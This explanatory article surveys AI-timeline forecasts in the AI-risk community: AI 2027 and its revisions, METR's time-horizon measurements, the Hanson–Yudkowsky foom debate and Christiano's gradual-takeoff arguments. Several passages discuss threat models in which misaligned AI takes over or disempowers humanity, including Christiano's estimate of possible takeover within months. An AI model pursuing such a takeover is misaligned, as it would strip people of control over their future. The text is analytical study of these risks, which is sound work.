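# Researchers who take AI risk seriously but expect AGI late

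## The AI-risk community, its short timelines and who disagreed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do about everything a capable human can do mentally. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. Many people make such forecasts, but those who have argued about them longest belong to a fairly small community that formed around the worry that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. Their forecasts affect practical decisions, such as whether to start a doctorate on how to control AGI, which would be foolish for a researcher who expects it in three years but might be wise for one who expects it in thirty.

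The core of the community is alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The community also includes professional and amateur forecasters, and effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good and often end up focusing on AI. They argue on three linked websites (LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum), in many personal newsletters, and at institutes clustered around Berkeley and Oxford. METR measures what AI models can do, Epoch AI collects data on the growth of the field, and the AI Futures Project writes scenarios. Some members work at AI companies and help build the technology they fear.

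Between 2022 and 2026, most of this community came to expect human-level AI within about a decade, and many of its prominent members expected it by 2030. A minority still expected it later, or by a different route.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline consists of a milestone and the probabilities of reaching it in different years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and probably the best-known advocate of short timelines, publishes his whole distribution, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's milestone was an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year for its arrival, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by that date. His 80% interval, which leaves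 out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Most people who hear "2030" from such a forecaster will think it means about 2029 to 2031. Ord imagines a policymaker who sees the full curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary of Kokotajlo's view, and of his own.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by years. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about systems better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Such a system might still be very bad at other work, such as running a shop. Ord prefers to forecast transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch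 AI, usually forecasts the full automation of remote work, meaning AI can do the jobs that people now do entirely by computer.

People often confuse the question of when AGI will arrive with two others. One is how fast takeoff will be. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans, and it is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. The other is how dangerous the resulting AI would be. A person can hold almost any combination of views on the three questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone, but they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that they have no special knowledge of the date. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, expects AGI to come from an algorithm that nobody has found yet, with a very fast takeoff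 once somebody finds it.

### AI 2027, its revisions and a survey

The forecast that dissenters most often have in mind is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarised the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, the US government draws the AI companies into an arrangement similar to defence contracting, and China steals the leading American model. Alexander's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Ord says the scenario's writers already saw 2027 as an early, illustrative case when they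 were writing, though much of the press reported it as a precise prediction.

They then revised their forecasts, at first to later dates. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in the autumn of 2025 programmers found AI agents too unreliable to use, and that GPT-5 had disappointed the public. By January 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, and Kokotajlo conceded that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian.

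A few months later their timelines shortened again. Their milestone this time was the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. One reason was that the measured length of programming tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. Another was Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage with 80% success from three years to one. If doublings keep taking four months, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

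In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved again, by more than before. METR had published a study of Anthropic from the inside, which estimated that the company was making AI progress at nearly twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to take over AI research, went from about 2030 to 2027. The whole group now expects that milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down, and its members put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these figures. He thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some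 people are overreacting.

So in nineteen months the same small group went from a story set in 2027 to dates in the early 2030s and back to 2027. The milestones differ slightly, and all the dates fall within Kokotajlo's own interval. Still, it is hard to rely much on a median that can move three years between quarterly updates.

The wider community was less extreme. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risk, polled their guests, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The poll defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Among respondents, 22% gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and 73% did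 by 2035. The definition includes physical work, and one respondent would have answered one to three years sooner if the question had covered only computer jobs.

Nobody in the room gave a median later than 2045. Erdil gives that year for remote work alone, which is an easier milestone, so his forecast is later than all of theirs.

The same people put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Those with shorter timelines tended to be more worried, but the correlation was only −0.25, which fits the point that when AGI arrives and how dangerous it will be are separate questions. The sample is clearly skewed, since the organisers invited people who already thought the risk was worth devoting their careers to, and critics complained that the participants came largely from one cluster of like-minded institutions. But it is roughly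 the right sample for showing the views that the dissenters disagree with.

### METR's time horizons

Both of the revisions towards earlier dates leaned on METR, and its time-horizon series is the nearest thing the short-timelines view has to a central exhibit. The method is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. (For some tasks it has to fall back on expert estimates.) A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human working time. In simple form,

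p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a human, and b the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do. How long the model can run unattended is a different matter, and people often confuse the two.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the length of tasks that successive AI models could manage, up to the spring. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 followed at 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 at 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.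 Task length doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024 and, by Wiblin's estimate, about every four months since.

By that point METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, METR cannot put an upper bound on its ability, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 hours to 66. David Rein, who works at METR, insisted that the group meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy", Lee reports. When METR added Mythos to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

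On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a suite of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the suite that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year in about twenty months, which helps explain why people who trust this trend expect AGI soon.

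Whether to trust METR's time-horizon measure depends on what the tasks leave out. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, because the human testers come to each task without context and because a program has to be able to score the result. Wiblin suggests that somebody who knows the code well might need a tenth of the time in some cases. The 50% success rate also averages uneven results. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

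In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes much further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the human testers are a tiny sample drawn from METR's own circles. This seems the weaker of his objections, since slow or fast testers would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope, unless the bias grows with the length of the task. His objection that the tasks are artificial is harder to answer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the extrapolations with data on how OpenAI's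 staff use its models, and finds that the 80% horizon on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. Much of the case for later dates rests on this gap between tasks a program can grade and other work.

### Who counts as a dissenter

The forecasts that count as "late" have become much earlier. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that in 2016 it took an 8,500-word post to defend a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. She remembers "short timelines" as meaning that it might come in ten or twenty years, and "long timelines" as meaning that nothing suggested it would come in the next thirty, so preparing was a waste of time. By 2025, many proponents of long timelines were saying ten or twenty years. A dissenter in 2010 might have said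 a century or more, but by 2025 people considered Erdil a sceptic when he said 2045. Matthew Barnett, who had a reputation as "a long AI timelines guy", had by then moved towards shorter ones in *Updating my AI timelines*.

The shift to short timelines is limited to the AI-risk community. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Toner that someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed.

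Those physicists are sceptics of AGI, but not dissenters in the sense used here. A dissenter thinks transformative AI could really happen and change everything, and argues about it with the community, on its forums and podcasts and in its terms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have debated the AI 2027 team at length, but they reject the community's framing. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the team's biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic", because the team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years that would make their objections irrelevant.

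People can pass this test without agreeing about the danger. Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with the community since before it had a name, doubts much of the standard case for AI risk, which is that a sufficiently capable AI would probably have goals at odds with ours and the power to act on them. So do Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour. Byrnes accepts most of the standard case.

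The years below belong to different milestones, so the gaps between them are only partly gaps in belief.

| Name | Milestone | Median or range | Stated | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Human-level AI | A century or more, at past rates of progress | 2012 | Progress comes from many small advances across the economy |
| Paul Christiano | Takeover by AIs | Possible within 6 to 12 months | November 2026 | Long argued that takeoff would be gradual |
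| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | 2025 | Better software alone cannot make up for scarce computing power and data |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 | 2025 | Models do not improve with experience as employees do |
| Steven Byrnes | Brain-like AGI | Depends on a discovery | 2025 | Language models are the wrong kind of algorithm |
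| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Thane Ruthenis and others | AGI | Varies by person | 2023 to 2025 | Some essential idea is still missing |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | 2026 | Scaling is getting expensive, and informed people disagree widely |

Christiano, an alignment researcher, is included here because he argued for years against a sudden takeoff. Unlike the others, he is now among the people in the community most alarmed about how soon AGI could arrive, and Zvi reports that he has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

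## Robin Hanson and the 2008 debate on sudden AI takeoff

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2008 he shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) then hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. Late that year the two argued on the blog about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an event the community calls "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts along with a live debate from 2011.

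Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

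Hanson doubted a sudden takeoff because he thought capability consisted mostly of many small things that people have to collect. Although the date of AGI was a side issue in this debate, his view also gave him a reason to expect human-level software late, since people seemed to have collected few of those things by 2008.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving each other. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

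The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about computers and had many years' head start, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users as well as a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

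Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor is how directly a competitor's output feeds into its own improvement. A better text editor helps an engineer a little, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain.

### Yudkowsky's case for foom

Yudkowsky described intelligence as a kind of optimization, the ability to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. A working car is such a target, since nearly every other arrangement of its atoms would be useless for travel. Evolution also hits small targets, but more slowly.

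He then distinguished the process that optimizes from the things it produces. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not improve evolution. Very occasionally a product did change the process and speed it up, as when sexual reproduction let evolution recombine genes. Human science builds on earlier science much as new species build on old ones, while the brains that do the science have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers.

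An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed (dx/dt = c), the distance covered grows linearly, but if speed is proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), it grows exponentially. Human progress was already accelerating with a fixed brain, so he expected a much steeper curve once the brain improved too. He thought that an AI below some threshold of ability could not usefully improve itself and its curve would stay flat, while above the threshold its ability would grow explosively, or "go foom". He expected only a narrow range of conditions to produce anything in between.

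An obvious objection to a sudden takeoff is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky replied that evolution produced humans from earlier apes under roughly constant selection pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is some evidence about how hard improvements were to find up to human intelligence, but it isn't clear why the same pattern should continue beyond it.

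Two further beliefs made Yudkowsky's scenario local as well as fast. He thought very few discoveries were missing, and by the 2011 debate he was suggesting about ten, perhaps with only one or two that really mattered. He also thought hardware was hardly an obstacle, since he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. If both were true, a small team could build such a mind in a basement.

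### Hanson's reply

Hanson first tried to test against history the idea that changes to the optimizer itself drive progress. If they do, he reasoned, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of evolution and of human culture, and smaller ones with writing and science. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have sped up growth by similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the time of farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was of little use to farmers.

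Yudkowsky said that growth was the wrong thing to measure. If a new wolf is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy, it may replace the old wolf while the total number of wolves falls, even though evolution has found a better design. He claimed only the rough qualitative conclusion that progress should speed up if the minds doing the research became faster. Hanson answered that anyone who could not connect his abstractions to the historical record needed other data to connect them to.

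Both had a point. A theory that fits any possible growth record gets no support from the actual one. But human engineers produced the trends that economists extrapolate, and it is risky to extend those trends past the point where something else replaces the engineers. Hanson himself gave a quarter to a half chance that his historical pattern would not continue.

Hanson thought AI needs content, meaning all the particular things a mind knows, more than it needs a clever architecture, meaning the general design that does the learning. He took this view partly from Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb. After Eurisko's progress stalled, Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and he started Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible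 and admired Cyc. He granted that big insights exist, but thought the sizes of insights roughly follow a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones.

He also expected AI developers to copy and trade with one another. New technologies usually start with many designs and then settle on a standard one, so that an improvement made in one place can be used everywhere. In one post he wrote that the best competitor's lead over the second best grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks, when firms share standards, or when they need each other's products. One form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of its rivals, but no single farming people or industrial firm did, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. So he expected machine intelligence to make the whole economy take off together.

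Yudkowsky thought trade of this kind was unlikely because the AI designs of 2008 had almost nothing in common. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, so their later thoughts about apples would be in different languages.

### Twenty years and 5 to 10% of the way

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson described going back to a conference in his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. He thought this was good, given how hard the problem is.

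He guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it started to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If f is the share covered in 20 years and the pace stays constant, the whole journey takes 20/f years, of which 20 have passed:

years left = 20/f − 20

This gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson summarized it as at least a century and maybe a great many centuries. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on brain emulations, he wrote that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries, and that a broadly capable AI would probably need longer because it depends on most of the subfields.

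He kept asking people until 2017. These are some of the answers, with the year each field would reach human level at a constant pace.

| Respondent | Field | Asked | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
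| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | Not given | Before 1993 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3994 |
| Timothy Meese | Early vision | 2014 | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Henry Kautz | Natural language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 2396 |

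The arithmetic is fine, but nearly all of the result comes from the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles every d years, and did so during the 20 years in question. Then

years left = d × log₂(1 + (2^(20/d) − 1)/f) − 20

If f is 5% and the pace of progress doubles every twenty years, the estimate falls from 380 years to 68. If the pace doubles every ten years, it falls to 39, or about 2051 counting from 2012. So someone can accept every percentage in the survey and still expect AGI within a working lifetime.

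The pace was changing while Hanson was asking about it. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, covers about 15 respondents. Four saw acceleration, two saw a slowdown, three saw no change and six gave no answer. All four who saw acceleration answered in 2014 or later. Three of them said it had started within the previous few years, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took off.

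Hanson's result also depends on whom he asked. AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016 and extrapolated in the same way. Counting from 2020, its median was 36 years, against 372 for Hanson's sample. (An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly 372.) Hanson suggested that his figure was longer because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. This seems to explain part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with under ten years gave 24.

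If most of the progress was recent, a veteran's twenty-year average would include many slow years that a newcomer never saw, so the newcomer would have the better estimate of the current pace. Later events favour this explanation over the possibility that newcomers are too easily impressed.

Hanson had a good reason for choosing fields as people had defined them twenty years earlier, because anyone choosing in hindsight can pick the areas that went well and report great progress. But this meant that nobody in his sample assessed progress in neural networks or in machine learning as a whole, and the methods that advanced fastest were those that spanned the old fields.

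It is also doubtful that people can measure the distance at all. When Hanson asked Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, Norvig gave no percentage and said speech recognition and translation had gone from not usable to usable. Kautz's estimate of 10% for language puts human level in 2196, but seven years after he gave it, the public was using GPT-4 to write essays and code. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some researchers might picture steady exponential growth and not call it acceleration, or might expect a few fast fields to produce AGI before the others catch up. In either case, Hanson's calculation would give far too long a timeline, even if the answers were honest and well informed.

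### Emulations first, then an economy that doubles every month

Hanson expected machine intelligence within a century in 2008 but talked of centuries in 2012, because the earlier forecast included brain emulations and the later one covered only software that people write. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a scan detailed enough that the model thinks as the person would. Building one requires good scanners, powerful computers and accurate models of brain cells, but not an understanding of how intelligence works. In 2008 Hanson estimated from the trends that emulations would arrive between 2028 and 2068. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades off, so he guessed that emulations would come first. Because an em could also do a human's mental work, his forecast for AGI of any kind was much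 earlier than the survey suggests.

Once ems exist, he expects very fast change. He argues that growth has been fairly steady for long periods, with rare jumps to a faster mode. Hanson and Yudkowsky date the start of these modes to about 600 million years ago for animal brains, 2 million for humans, 10,000 for farming and 200 for industry. The human, farming and industrial transitions raised the growth rate by similar factors. If another transition does the same, it will take a few years at most, and the economy will then double in a week to a month. Hanson thought the world was perhaps already due for another transition, and would be well overdue in a century.

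An economy that grows 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years, while one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Emulations could make monthly doubling possible because their owners could copy a skilled worker like any other software, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

Yudkowsky objected to forecasting a growth rate without saying what would cause it. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years if the next big invention were a pill that added five IQ points, but he found it absurd to predict a one-month doubling for both that pill and a superintelligence. Hanson replied that his figure was an average over possible next innovations, and that he did not claim they would all produce the same growth rate.

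Hanson thinks the world could become unrecognisable within a few years, but that many competing owners and ems would take part in the change. Paul Christiano later also defined slow takeoff by economic doublings, though much longer ones.

Emulation has not progressed on the schedule he predicted. The 2023 LessWrong essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts emulations as far off as they were in 2008, but describes AI as well on its way. His range begins less than two years from now.

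### Hanson in the era of language models

By the time of *The Age of Em*, Hanson had put most of his effort into the emulation scenario. He also wrote a research proposal asking for three years to study the alternative, a world with many competing AIs in which human-level ability comes from a fairly steady accumulation of software tools. This scenario applies the content view from 2008 to ordinary software.

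In September 2019, Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would know more about the problem later and that money spent now would not be available then, so there has to be a special reason to act early. This argument is reasonable if AGI is two centuries away, but much less so if there might be only ten years in which to learn more.

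Language models do not seem to have persuaded Hanson that AGI is near. In 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, a commenter on the LessWrong essay wrote that he still thought AGI was fairly far off. The clearest estimate attributed to him is still the 2016 figure of two to four centuries, which is based on survey answers from before the first GPT model.

Hanson differs from most of the community about what would count as a disaster. His own list of interviews, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes one from August 2023 titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". The 2023 essay puts his probability of AI doom below 1%. Another commenter there called this a common misreading, and recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance of human extinction within one year of human-level AI. Both could be true if Hanson regards AIs that replace humans and build an interesting civilisation as descendants,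 whereas Yudkowsky would call the same future doom.

Liron Shapira debated Hanson more recently, hoping to add a final chapter to the 2008 exchange. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, he compares Hanson to a pufferfish because each claim, when questioned, turns out to be connected to a network of studies and other claims. These connections help explain how Hanson could be wrong about several individual predictions without giving up his general view.

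### Who predicted deep learning better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews predictions from the debate that can now be checked against events, comparing how surprised each man's readers would have been by what happened. It concludes that Hanson did a little better.

The evidence on hardware most clearly supports Hanson. In 2011 he said that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architectures deserve only small credit. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, started the deep learning boom. Neural networks were an old idea, and AlexNet succeeded mostly because its makers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. From then until 2020 the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. Someone who believed that a 1996 desktop could run a human-level mind would not have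 expected this.

Yudkowsky has since replied that modern AI uses so much hardware because researchers are not clever enough to manage with less. This might be true, and Steven Byrnes now argues something similar, but it does not make the prediction correct. A commenter on the essay offered a better defence, a thought experiment about sending things back to 2008. Given a stack of modern chips, researchers then might eventually have invented today's methods, but given the papers that describe those methods, they would probably have got a long way on the computers they had and then bought bigger ones.

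The essay again favours Hanson on sharing. As he expected, designs converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text, whoever finds it. The evidence on sharing learned content is more mixed. Developers can attach a vision system to a language model without great difficulty, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. But commenters pointed out that averaging generally works only for networks that share their early training, and that companies mostly retrain each new model and throw the old one away. Large language models from different companies can hardly share learned content except by training on each other's text, which looks more like Yudkowsky's two AIs with the apple.

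Yudkowsky was plainly right about Cyc, which he called bogus in 2008. Hanson thought serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge, and said AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writing. Language models learned from random human writing and don't need Cyc.

The debate over content is harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a good architecture can discard centuries of human skill, while Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II did need human data to get started, as the essay points out. Language models need far more, including a large fraction of everything people have written. Hanson was right that content matters enormously, but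 he was wrong about how AIs would get it. People had already put the content online for other reasons, so nobody had to type it in again, and the importance of content no longer implied that AGI would come late.

Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about generality. One fairly simple kind of network can now write programs, translate and describe pictures, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation that different skills would need many separate modules. Yudkowsky has since claimed that he predicted this in the debate, using the example that humans have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars. According to the essay, a search of the whole book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find it. Yudkowsky also did not expect neural networks to be the route. He later admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he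 argued to Hanson.

The two men's supporters also disagree about whether progress came from a few insights or from many. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. One commenter replied that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that most of the rest was more computing power and the engineering to use it. Another suspected that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true.

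The concentration of AI development matters most for judging foom. A handful of companies with enormous budgets now train all the strongest models, which is far from the large community of tool builders that Hanson described. But these companies' models remain close in capability. Both OpenAI and Anthropic models have led METR's time-horizon series since 2025, and the series has climbed over several years without the overnight jump that Yudkowsky feared. So far, this is closer to the world Hanson described, in which information leaks and rivals stay close.

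Hanson and Yudkowsky were really arguing about what happens when AI improves AI, which has only recently begun. Yudkowsky argued that progress would either flatline or explode ("foom"), but the AI-driven speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic fits neither description. That speed-up might be about to grow much faster, or AI might be another useful tool, like Engelbart's. Hanson's survey can't help decide which, because its respondents were describing a field in which people did all the research.

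## Paul Christiano and gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. He told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20% worse in expectation. He also took over Hanson's side of the foom debate. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes him as the new advocate for gradual takeoff, but adds that he is a gradualist only in relative terms, since he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

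Christiano reached Hanson's conclusion with a simpler argument that applies to nearly any technology. He disagreed with many of Hanson's claims about how messy intelligence is, and thought they distracted from this argument. The argument includes no estimate of how far away AGI is, so someone can accept all of it and still expect AGI in five years.

### What "slow" means here

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

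If output doubles in T years, it grows each year by

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. World output was growing by 3 or 4% a year when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the test. In the "slow" scenario, then, the world economy grows roughly five times as fast as usual for four years, and then even faster.

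Hardly anyone outside this debate would call that slow. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which a takeoff lasting months or years is only "moderate". A LessWrong post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because outsiders will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that AGI is far away.

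Even a takeoff that passes the test could feel abrupt. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that AI output triples every year. Here is that case with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
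| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. But in the first of those years, the AI boom adds only about two percentage points to growth. Tripling each year is also roughly the fastest AI output can grow in a slow takeoff. If it grows much faster, the first one-year doubling of total output comes before any four-year doubling is complete, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition even though growth is smooth throughout.

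### Why weaker versions should come first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases his case for gradual takeoff on two claims. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it earlier. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would change the world nearly as much as AGI itself.

Christiano expects investment to make takeoff gradual. Suppose someone can raise a sum X to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising X/2 to train an AI that could merely transform the world, since its owner would get six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the investment before that. If people fund each improvement as soon as it is profitable, no very large improvement is left to make all at once, and the gains arrive over years.

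Christiano treats self-improvement in the same way. Before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. At some point AI makes the whole field, with its human researchers and all its practical delays, twice as productive. He guessed that AI might take about a year to double in impact at the stage when it matches human researchers, and that later doublings might take six months and then three. If the times kept halving, all the doublings together would take

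12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months

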